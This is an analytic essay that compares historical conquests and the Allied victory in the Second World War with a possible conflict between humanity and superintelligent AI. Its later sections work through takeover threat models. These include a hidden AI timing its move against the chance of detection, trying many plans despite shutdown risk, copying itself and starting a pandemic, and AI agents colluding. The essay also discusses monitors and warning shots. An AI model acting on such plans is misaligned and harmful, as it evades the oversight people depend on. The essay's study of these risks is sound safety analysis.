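### The conquests as a precedent for AI takeover

In a 2020 post about the conquistadors, Kokotajlo argues that small groups have conquered large regions with a tiny share of the world's resources, a modest advantage in technology and cunning, little knowledge of their targets, and serious quarrels among themselves. He was responding to some people's belief that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world, and he concludes that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people often think. He warns that he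 is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. In response, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but argued that even if smallpox had killed 90 per cent of the population, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. Barnett answered that a society that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by far more than 90 per cent. Kokotajlo later read several histories and withdrew the limitation.

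He was right that disease cannot account for Cortés's early progress. His estimate that Cortés had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent, is less well supported. It relies partly on the belief that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. He took this from William Prescott's history of the 1840s, which repeats the story of the early arrest. If Townsend and Brooks are right, Cortés spent most of those months as a guest who could not safely leave his quarters.

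The importance of native allies weakens the argument less, since Kokotajlo describes conquest as a way of gathering allies. But it means the cases are a precedent for an outsider who joins an existing conflict and ends up controlling the winning side. The Spanish were also less isolated than his description suggests. Most of the Spaniards who fought at the siege arrived by ship after Cortés had landed, and the prospect of more reinforcements helped keep his allies loyal.

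His claim that the technological advantage was modest is harder to defend. Townsend considers it large enough to decide the war, and Diamond traces it to thousands of years of earlier farming. If they are right, the fall of the Aztec and Inca empires is weak evidence of what an AI could do with a small lead. Albuquerque's campaigns are then the better precedent because his opponents had their own ships and cannon, although he captured only ports.

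## The Allied victory in the Second World War: resources or turning points?

The side with more people and factories won the Second World War, whereas small Spanish forces had overthrown the Aztec and Inca empires. Between 1939 and 1942 the Axis powers (Germany, Italy and Japan) conquered most of continental Europe and much of east Asia. By September 1945 the Allies, led by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had defeated all three. Historians disagree about whether Allied resources made this result likely or it depended on a few battles that could have gone the other way.

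### What each side produced

The economic historian Mark Harrison makes the case for resources in *The economics of World War II* (1998). He compares the coalitions by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Counting the great powers that were on each side in 1942, the Allies produced twice as much as the Axis in 1941 and 3.1 times as much in 1944. They also made far more weapons.

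| Production, 1942–44 | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 |
| Guns | 1,208,000 | 395,000 | 3.1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 184,200 | 39,600 | 4.7 |
| Major naval vessels (submarines only for Germany) | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 |

In *Why the Rich Won* (2004), Harrison argues that a country's size and wealth before the war mattered much more than its plans in determining what it could send to the front. Poor economies tended to break down under attack. As factories switched to weapons, they had less to sell to farmers, who then sent less food to the cities. The Soviet Union was poor too, but it avoided this breakdown and was spending 61 per cent of its national income on the war by 1942.

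Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Hitler invaded the Soviet Union largely because Germany had less land and fewer raw materials than the United States and the British Empire. According to WorldCat's description of the book, Hitler's armies were never strong enough to beat either Britain or the Soviet Union, and he had no serious plan for defeating the United States. Germany also had little room to win by mobilising sooner, since by Harrison's figures it was already spending 52 per cent of its national income on the war in 1941, about the same as Britain.

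In a VoxEU column, Phillips O'Brien, who wrote *How the War Was Won* (2015), reports that the German army received only about a third of the country's munitions, while aircraft took half or more. He concludes that Allied planes and ships decided the war by destroying weapons before they reached a battlefield. They cut off raw materials, bombed factories and attacked transport. In the second half of 1943, bombing kept German aircraft output 10 per cent below what planners expected.

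Land battles destroyed comparatively little equipment. O'Brien puts German tank losses at Kursk, the huge Soviet–German battle of July 1943, at about 0.2 per cent of annual output, by which he seems to mean output of all munitions. *Your Book Review*, a reader's review of his book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Germany lost about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten heaviest days and built more than 12,000 that year. Those losses were about 3 per cent of the year's armoured vehicle production, which was only 5 to 10 per cent of munitions output.

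### Turning resources into fighting power

Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) is the best-known argument that resources were not enough. Kirkus Reviews (1996) quotes his conclusion that the Allies won because they turned economic strength into fighting power and their people's moral energies into a will to win. They might have failed to do either. A blog summary, *Richard Overy, Why the Allies Won* (2008), gives his example of June 1941, when Germany attacked with 3,648 tanks and won the first battles even though the Soviet Union had about 15,000.

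The Atlantic supply route is another example. American supplies could help Britain only if they crossed the ocean, and in 1942 Allied merchant fleets lost 7.8 million tons of shipping, mostly to submarines. According to a New York Review of Books review of Paul Kennedy's *Engineers of Victory*, the Allies overcame these losses with long-range aircraft, better radar and improved escort groups. In December 1942 they also began to read German naval messages again.

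The same review points out that Germany was just as inventive, producing jet fighters and ballistic missiles, and still lost. Harrison argues that leadership, organisation and morale tended to become roughly equal as the war went on, because defeat usually made the losing side improve. Armies rarely collapsed from low morale alone. Unlike the Axis, the Allies could survive serious mistakes while they learned.

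Harrison's and Overy's views are more similar than they first appear. Harrison accepts that German and Japanese troops often fought better than equal numbers of Allied troops, and that Britain and the United States needed about three times their opponents' strength to be sure of winning. He also says resources matter only if a country survives long enough to use them. He and Overy differ mainly over how likely the Allies were to survive and improve. That likelihood depends on the date, because the coalitions changed so much.

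### The balance before and after 1941

The table uses Harrison's figures for 1941 throughout, so the ratio changes only because countries enter the war. It leaves out Britain's overseas empire, including Canada and India, and counts occupied France as part of the Axis economy.

| Date | Great powers fighting the Axis | Their output, billions | Axis output, billions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
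| Early 1941 | Britain | $344 | $715 | 0.5 |
| July 1941 | Britain, Soviet Union | $703 | $715 | 1.0 |
| Late December 1941 | Britain, Soviet Union, United States | $1,797 | $911, including Japan | 2.0 |

Allied superiority therefore came from two Axis decisions, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 and Japan's attack on the United States that December. Germany declared war on the United States four days later. Anyone who attributes the Allied victory to the resources of the 1942 coalition must also explain why that coalition formed.

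If Tooze is right about Hitler's motives, a war with the Soviet Union was always likely. The New York Review of Books goes further, arguing that the Axis powers' aims made their defeat certain. But those aims do not explain when the United States entered the war, or whether Britain and the Soviet Union would still be fighting when it did.

Economic output did not predict the fall of France in 1940. In 1939 Britain and France together produced about 18 per cent more than Germany and Austria, even without their empires, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks. If the attack had failed, Germany would have faced the long war it wanted to avoid, against opponents with better access to overseas trade. The Allies would probably still have won, perhaps much sooner. The fall of France mattered because it gave the Axis a realistic chance of winning.

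### Rerunning the Battle of Britain

After defeating France, Germany tried to win control of the air over southern England so that it could invade. *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) uses daily records of losses and targets from July to October 1940 to estimate how easily Germany could have succeeded.

The method, called bootstrapping, treats each day of the battle as a sample of what a day's fighting could have been like. A computer builds 10,000 alternative campaigns by drawing days at random, and the same day can be drawn more than once. To test a different German strategy, the researchers make some days more likely to be drawn. For example, to model a campaign in which the Luftwaffe, the German air force, never switched from airfields to London, they fill the later part only with days like those before the switch.

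They also needed a rule for who wins. They estimated the strength of Fighter Command, which defended Britain, by starting with 1,259 pilots in early July, adding 11 new ones a day and subtracting losses. Each new pilot counted as only 0.85 of a pilot because beginners were more likely to be shot down. They assumed Germany would invade if this strength stayed below a threshold for ten days before a date with suitable tides.

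Nobody knows what the threshold should be, so the researchers worked backwards from three possible opinions of Britain's chances in the real battle. A 50 per cent chance of winning implies a threshold of about 1,438 pilots, an 84 per cent chance implies 1,383, and a 97.7 per cent chance implies about 1,329. The researchers then used these thresholds to calculate Britain's chances under other strategies.

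| German strategy | Coin toss | Britain favoured | Britain almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 50% | 84% | 97.7% |
| No switch to London | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Mainly airfields, never London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Campaign starts three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Earlier start and no switch to London | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Earlier start, mainly airfields, never London | About 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

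The change in strategy greatly reduces Britain's chances, whatever a historian thinks of the real battle. The results support the common view that bombing London was a mistake, but an earlier start would have helped Germany more.

These figures probably overstate how close Germany came. Drawing days at random assumes that one day's fighting does not affect the next and that Britain would not have responded to heavier losses. Britain could have moved squadrons north of the Thames or brought in fighters from elsewhere. The scenario without the switch to London also fills a month with repeats of just 14 days, from 24 August to 6 September.

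The earlier start is less realistic still. It makes the period containing the heaviest attacks before the Luftwaffe switched to bombing London last 51 days instead of 30. But France was still fighting in June, and the Luftwaffe had lost 1,428 aircraft there. Fagan and colleagues accept that Germany had no real opportunity to begin so soon.

Britain could also have lost the air battle without losing the war. In the simulation, a German victory in the air only leads Germany to attempt an invasion, which would have had to get past the Royal Navy. A historian who gives Germany a 16 per cent chance of winning the air battle, and then a one in four chance of landing successfully, should put the chance of conquest at 4 per cent. If Germany had nevertheless forced Britain out of the war, the United States would have lost its main base for attacking Germany, and a German victory in Europe would have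 been much more likely.

### Moscow

In December 1941 the Soviet army stopped the Germans outside Moscow and pushed them back. Harrison dates the influence of economic factors from this battle, because it ended Germany's hope of a quick victory. Losing the city might not have made the Soviet Union surrender. But a Soviet collapse would have been the event most likely to change who won the war after the fall of France.

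In 1943 the United States and Britain alone produced almost twice as much as the Axis. But they had 13.8 million people in their armed forces, compared with 17 million on the Axis side. The Soviet Union added 11.9 million and was fighting most of the German army. Without the Soviet Union, the western Allies would have had to land in France against a much larger German force. They might still have won by building up for longer or by using the atomic bomb once they had it in 1945, or they might have made peace.

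Soviet survival was uncertain. Russia had collapsed in the First World War, and China's economy had disintegrated when Japan invaded in 1937. The Soviet economy was about the same size as Germany's in 1940, but only 70 per cent as large by 1942. Harrison thinks Soviet morale came close to failing that year.

Some smaller events also helped the Allies. According to The New York Review of Books, Stalin moved 400,000 experienced troops to the Moscow front after Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, convinced him that Japan would not attack. But the review argues that the Soviet Union had too many resources for Germany to defeat it with a single blow.

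### Midway

Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American code-breakers worked out where the Japanese fleet was going. In the battle, the United States sank four Japanese aircraft carriers and lost one of its own. Luck played a large part, because American dive-bombers happened to arrive while the Japanese fighters were busy with an earlier attack.

Suppose the United States had lost all three of its carriers at Midway and sunk none. By the end of 1943 it had commissioned 16 new carriers, seven large and nine light. Japan did not complete another large, purpose-built carrier until March 1944. Harrison's figures for major naval vessels in 1943 are 2,654 for the United States and 122 for Japan.

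An American defeat would have left Hawaii and the route to Australia more exposed, and might have delayed the advance across the Pacific by a year or more, but it would have done little to stop American shipyards. Japan's best hope was that the United States would lose the will to fight, which seems unlikely after Pearl Harbor.

### Stalingrad

Germany's defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943 began its long retreat in the east. In his review of O'Brien's book, *World War II* (2015), Harrison repeats his earlier estimate that the battle cost Germany 800,000 men, 2,000 tanks and 10,000 guns. O'Brien replies that such equipment losses were not out of proportion to German production. Germany built 10,700 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943, so it could replace 2,000 in little more than two months.

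The 800,000 men were much harder to replace, since they made up nearly a tenth of Germany's armed forces. Harrison also objects that O'Brien gives too little weight to territory, which countries need for factories and airfields. He now thinks that no single theatre decided the war, but that a Soviet defeat would have made it much longer.

A German victory at Stalingrad would have made that defeat more likely but would not have caused it directly. The Soviet Union built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, almost four times as many as Germany, and American mobilisation was well under way. The war would most likely have been longer and more destructive. This conclusion is less certain than the one about Midway, because the Soviet Union was shorter of food and manpower than the United States was of ships.

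### Why conquest did not keep feeding itself

Early victories helped the Axis to some extent. Italy joined the war when France was about to fall, and Finland, Hungary and Romania later fought beside Germany. By 1942 the Axis had taken over territories where nearly 350 million people had lived before the war. At 1938 levels of output, the Allies' economic advantage over the enlarged Axis was only 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China.

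But Germany could use only part of what it captured. France had produced about half as much as Germany before the war. Its output then fell sharply, and Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of what remained. In 1941 that was worth about 40 to 50 billion dollars, or roughly a tenth of Germany's own output. Germany got a much smaller share from the poor farming regions of eastern Europe. France supplied as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union, whose farmland had been a main reason for Germany's invasion.

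Advancing also made supply more difficult. Germany never had more than a million tons of oil in reserve, while Britain had ten million in 1942. By the time the Soviet army surrounded the Germans at Stalingrad, the German tanks and trucks did not have enough fuel to break out. Japan had captured plenty of bauxite, the ore for aluminium, in the Dutch East Indies, but by 1944 it could not ship enough home to build the aircraft it had planned.

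The main check on the Axis's early lead was the new enemies its success created. Finland, Hungary and Romania, which joined the Axis side, had 28.5 million people between them, while the Soviet Union and the United States, which joined the Allies, had about 300 million. Countries do not always unite against the strongest power, and these two joined only after the Axis attacked them. They then shared weapons, bases and supplies much more than Germany and Japan did.

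From 1943, positive feedback favored the Allies. Air attacks left Germany and Japan short of fuel, so they cut pilot training, and poorly trained pilots crashed more often. O'Brien reports that both countries were losing as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat. Germany also moved fighters home to defend its cities, leaving its armies less protected. Several South American countries declared war on Germany in early 1945, when the result was no longer in doubt.

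### What people expected at the time

Overy wrote that "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual outcome". But according to The New York Review of Books, Fritz Todt, Hitler's armaments minister, told Hitler at the beginning of 1942 that Germany had lost the war because its enemies had so many more resources. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned Japan's prime minister in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence after that.

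Other well-informed people wrongly expected the Soviet Union to fall apart, including Hitler and Fedor von Bock, who commanded the advance on Moscow. Many of their soldiers had only summer uniforms. In June 1941 the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, passed on his military advisers' view that Germany would need one to three months to defeat the Soviet Union.

Todt and Yamamoto show that forecasters could foresee an Allied victory during the war, although people naturally remember the forecasts that came true. In the summer of 1940, a forecaster had good reason to expect Germany to keep control of Europe, since neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was fighting it. By January 1942 the Allies were the favourites, mainly because both countries were now at war with Germany, but that forecast still depended on the Soviet Union surviving another German offensive. After Stalingrad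 the main uncertainties were how long the war would last, how many people it would kill and which Allied armies would occupy which parts of Europe.

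## Would a conflict between humanity and advanced AI be contingent?

By January 1942, a forecaster could expect the Allies to win without knowing where the decisive battles would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks we can forecast a conflict with a much smarter AI in a similar way. He expects humanity to lose, although he doesn't claim to know how.

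### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart, so he would guess the same next move for either. Believing that Kasparov is better lets him predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won, even though it doesn't help him predict any move.

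His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He only has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. The prediction would be the same if the friend lived in another part of the city.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes another 2008 remark by Yudkowsky, that intelligence is not unpredictable in the way a random number generator is. Someone who chose chess moves at random would be as hard to predict as Kasparov, but would lose.

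One reader objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable end, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather, but the thermostat keeps the room at 20°C by correcting every change. The thermostat comparison is more useful because it suggests when the prediction would fail. A thermostat can't keep a house warm if the heater is too small or someone unplugs it.

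Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, apply the idea to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI better than any human at almost every mental task. Adler explains in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they separate "hard calls", which small changes in the world could alter, from "easy calls" about where a process will end up. They consider it an easy call that humanity would lose control of a superintelligence, but a hard call how it would kill people.

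Their examples of easy calls are predictable for different reasons. We can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water because melting is the combined result of a vast number of tiny events. We can be almost certain that a lottery ticket will lose because the odds against it are known and very long. The example closest to a conflict is the chess program Stockfish, which will beat you whatever moves it plays. But a stronger player wins reliably only if the gap in skill is large. On chess's Elo rating scale, a 100-point advantage gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and an 800-point advantage gives 99 per cent.

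The outcome of a conflict with AI would be easy to predict only if the AI had a similarly large intrinsic advantage and enough opportunity to use it. Stockfish's skill is no help if its opponent can switch off the computer. The outcome also must not depend on a few chance events, because skill can't make up for bad luck that ends the conflict.

### The case for a predictable defeat

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which compares humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could discover weapons and strategies that no human can foresee. It could also copy itself in minutes and might think thousands of times as fast as a person. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do 2.7 years' worth of human thinking every day.

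AI might not need such a large advantage. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* considers AI systems with roughly human abilities in research and planning. He argues that people would be in trouble if such systems worked together to overthrow humanity. His argument assumes less intelligent systems than the book's does, but it also assumes that they coordinate.

An AI could also choose when to start a conflict. Suppose a hidden AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning if it acted now, and each month of waiting adds 10 percentage points. If its developers have a 2 per cent chance each month of detecting or replacing it, it does best to wait nine months, which gives it an 83 per cent chance of winning. If that monthly risk is 15 per cent, it does best to wait five months, but its chance is only 27 per cent. Waiting therefore helps an AI much less when developers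 inspect their systems closely or replace them often, unless the replacement has the same goals.

It could also prepare for bad luck by having several plans. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories. Kraus objects that success at each step is far from guaranteed. A plan with six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, would succeed only 26 per cent of the time.

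But Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which plan an AI would use. If it had ten such plans, with independent chances of success, and could try them one after another, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one worked. The table shows how that chance changes if a failed plan can expose the AI and lead people to shut it down for good.

| Chance that a failed plan leads to a permanent shutdown | AI's overall chance of success with ten plans |
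|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 26% |

Having many plans makes the outcome predictable only if the AI can try another after one fails. The chess engine Stockfish can lose a piece and still win, but an AI may not get to try again if its developers catch it copying itself.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that some things are impossible to predict, however intelligent the forecaster is. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for about ten days, after which they are less accurate than historical averages.

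In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger considers a ball bouncing between three discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball starts slightly to one side of its expected path, it leaves the first disc at a slightly different angle, and the error grows at least fivefold by the time it reaches the next. An error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is enough for the ball to miss a disc.

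As in the doubling example, extra precision helps very little. Placing the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre keeps the error below a disc's radius for three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely extends this to only 11 bounces.

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger applies this to stories of AI takeover. In one, an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. Heninger considers this ridiculous because no intelligence could predict the whole chain. He also thinks chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, since even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. But he accepts that some human behaviour is predictable, and he hadn't yet checked how well existing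 brainwashing methods work.

The writer Gwern replied that controlling a system doesn't require a long-range forecast. Heninger himself describes how skilled pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. Engineers similarly use fast control systems to contain chaotic plasma in fusion reactors. Another reply, *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, points out that Heninger's argument would also seem to prove that humans can't plan. To show that an AI couldn't outsmart humanity, he would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful patterns in the world.

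Heninger's own numbers illustrate Gwern's point. If a device could correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would never exceed about half a millimetre, however long the game lasted. With corrections only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach about 6 cm and the ball would miss.

Steering therefore depends on frequent corrections. A commenter on *The Power of Intelligence*, a forum copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay, added that less intelligent opponents can undo an intervention if they respond faster. An AI hiding from its developers might have few chances to check on its plan and correct it, while one openly running a large part of the economy would have many.

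The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers have higher cognitive ability than mayors and chief executives. Heninger replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma. He thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that people could compete, and he doesn't conclude that humanity would win. Chaos is thus a good reason to doubt plans that need a long series of exact predictions, but it gives little reason to expect either side to win.

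### The case for an open contest

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AIs that are weak enough to study safely from the first one that could defeat humanity. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp division. If abilities improve gradually, the first AI to attempt a takeover might be only slightly better than its opponents at the skills it needs. If it failed, people would have a chance to learn from the attempt before a stronger AI tried.

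Humans would start with nearly all the physical resources. If an AI controlled a thousandth as much as humanity, then in the urn model it would have to be twice as fit as humanity to catch up at a feedback strength of 1.1, 32 times as fit at 1.5, and 1,000 times at 2. If the feedback strength is 1 or less, the fitter side eventually wins from any starting point. These figures are only illustrative, because competitors in the urn model can't attack each other or take each other's resources.

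One of Heninger's readers similarly noted that in the board game Go, even a perfect player will lose to an average one who starts with enough extra stones. Another reader answered that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can. Humanity's head start shrinks as companies let AI systems operate computers, laboratories and factories. A newcomer can also gain resources by recruiting allies, as the Spanish did in Mexico.

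A few early events could matter more than either side's skill. Kraus suggests using cheap AI models to read a more advanced system's memory and messages for signs of malice, and improving security at AI companies and biology laboratories. If such measures had a 30 per cent chance of exposing an AI before it could resist a shutdown, the AI's overall chance of winning could not exceed 70 per cent, however clever it was afterwards.

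A smaller disaster might also persuade governments to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether this will happen. They expect any warning to come from a weaker AI, because a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. The companies might then blame the disaster on human misuse, or claim that smarter AI would have prevented it.

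Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a shock would produce a sensible response. The COVID pandemic didn't lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts hadn't ruled out a laboratory leak. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials already wanted to remove. On their account, then, the effect of a warning depends on who is ready to use it.

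In August 2025 they described humanity's response to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug. OpenAI reacted more strongly to the Hugging Face attack, pausing training for two weeks, but that is weak evidence about what governments would do after a disaster.

Other AI systems might also oppose a takeover. Kraus notes that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate with one another instead. Kraus thinks alignment, giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe and might not have to be perfect to prevent that cooperation.

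The number of agents is a poor guide to how predictable they would be. If a billion agents are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice, so their choice of side would be more like one large event than a billion small ones. Agents with different training would be less likely to change sides together.

### Whether a conflict happens

People can disagree about whether there will be a conflict while agreeing about who would win it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build a superintelligence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If either view is right, the conflict Yudkowsky and Soares describe may never happen.

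Yudkowsky and Soares expect someone to build a superintelligence eventually unless people prevent it, which they think humanity can do. They therefore treat whether anyone builds one as contingent, and everyone's death as the convergent outcome if anyone does.

The most useful evidence would be how alignment methods perform across many companies and types of AI. Whichever company was ahead, conflict would be likely if all the methods failed in the same way when systems became more capable, and peace would be likely if they all worked. The outcome would be most contingent if only some methods worked, because it would then depend on who built the first superintelligence and how. An enforceable international ban would make differences between companies and methods less important.

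Yudkowsky's record is a reason for caution about his predictions of disaster. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The book treats predictions with dates as hard, so this failure doesn't refute its newer claim, but it suggests that Yudkowsky can mistake a hard prediction for an easy one. Shariatmadari adds that someone can be overconfident and still be right.

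### Who wins a given conflict

If a fully developed superintelligence with access to factories and laboratories fought humanity, there would be a strong case that humanity would predictably lose. The case is much weaker for an AI that is slightly better than human experts and still runs on computers its developers can switch off. Much of the disagreement about who would win is therefore about which kind of AI would fight first.

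The forecast would become more convergent if AI systems consistently beat skilled human defenders in realistic exercises, from many starting positions, and could recover after being detected. It would become more contingent if the results varied widely or if early detection usually stopped the AI. Results can change quickly, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. But that network had no human defenders, so the tests did not show how much early detection would help.

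### What happens over many conflicts

Even if humanity would probably win any one conflict, it might have to win many, because someone could build another AI after the first was defeated. A human defeat could be permanent. Humanity's chance of winning every conflict depends on whether each victory makes the next conflict safer. The table assumes that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of losing the first conflict.

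| Chance of losing later conflicts | Humanity survives 1 conflict | 10 conflicts | 100 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 10% divided by the number of the conflict (5% in the second, 3.3% in the third) | 90% | 74% | 59% |
| Halves each time | 90% | 81% | 81% |

If the risk stays constant, humanity will almost certainly lose eventually, even though it is more likely than not to win each conflict. If the risk halves each time, most of the danger comes in the first few conflicts, and humanity has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving however many follow. In the middle case, the risk keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent eventual defeat if the conflicts never stop.

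In *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam describes two ways of thinking about the long run. In one, which he calls chaos theory, small actions in a short period now decide the whole future. In the other, which resembles statistical mechanics (the physics of large numbers of particles), many AI systems develop gradually and the effects of individual events mostly cancel out. He leans about 90 per cent towards the second view. But events cancel out only if none of them is irreversible, and one successful takeover could permanently end human control.

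How quickly the risk falls depends partly on what developers learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the Apollo 1 fire and changed the spacecraft. They argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Each incident could make later systems safer if developers could identify and remove the cause, but if they only make the behaviour rarer, the next system may be just as dangerous and more capable.
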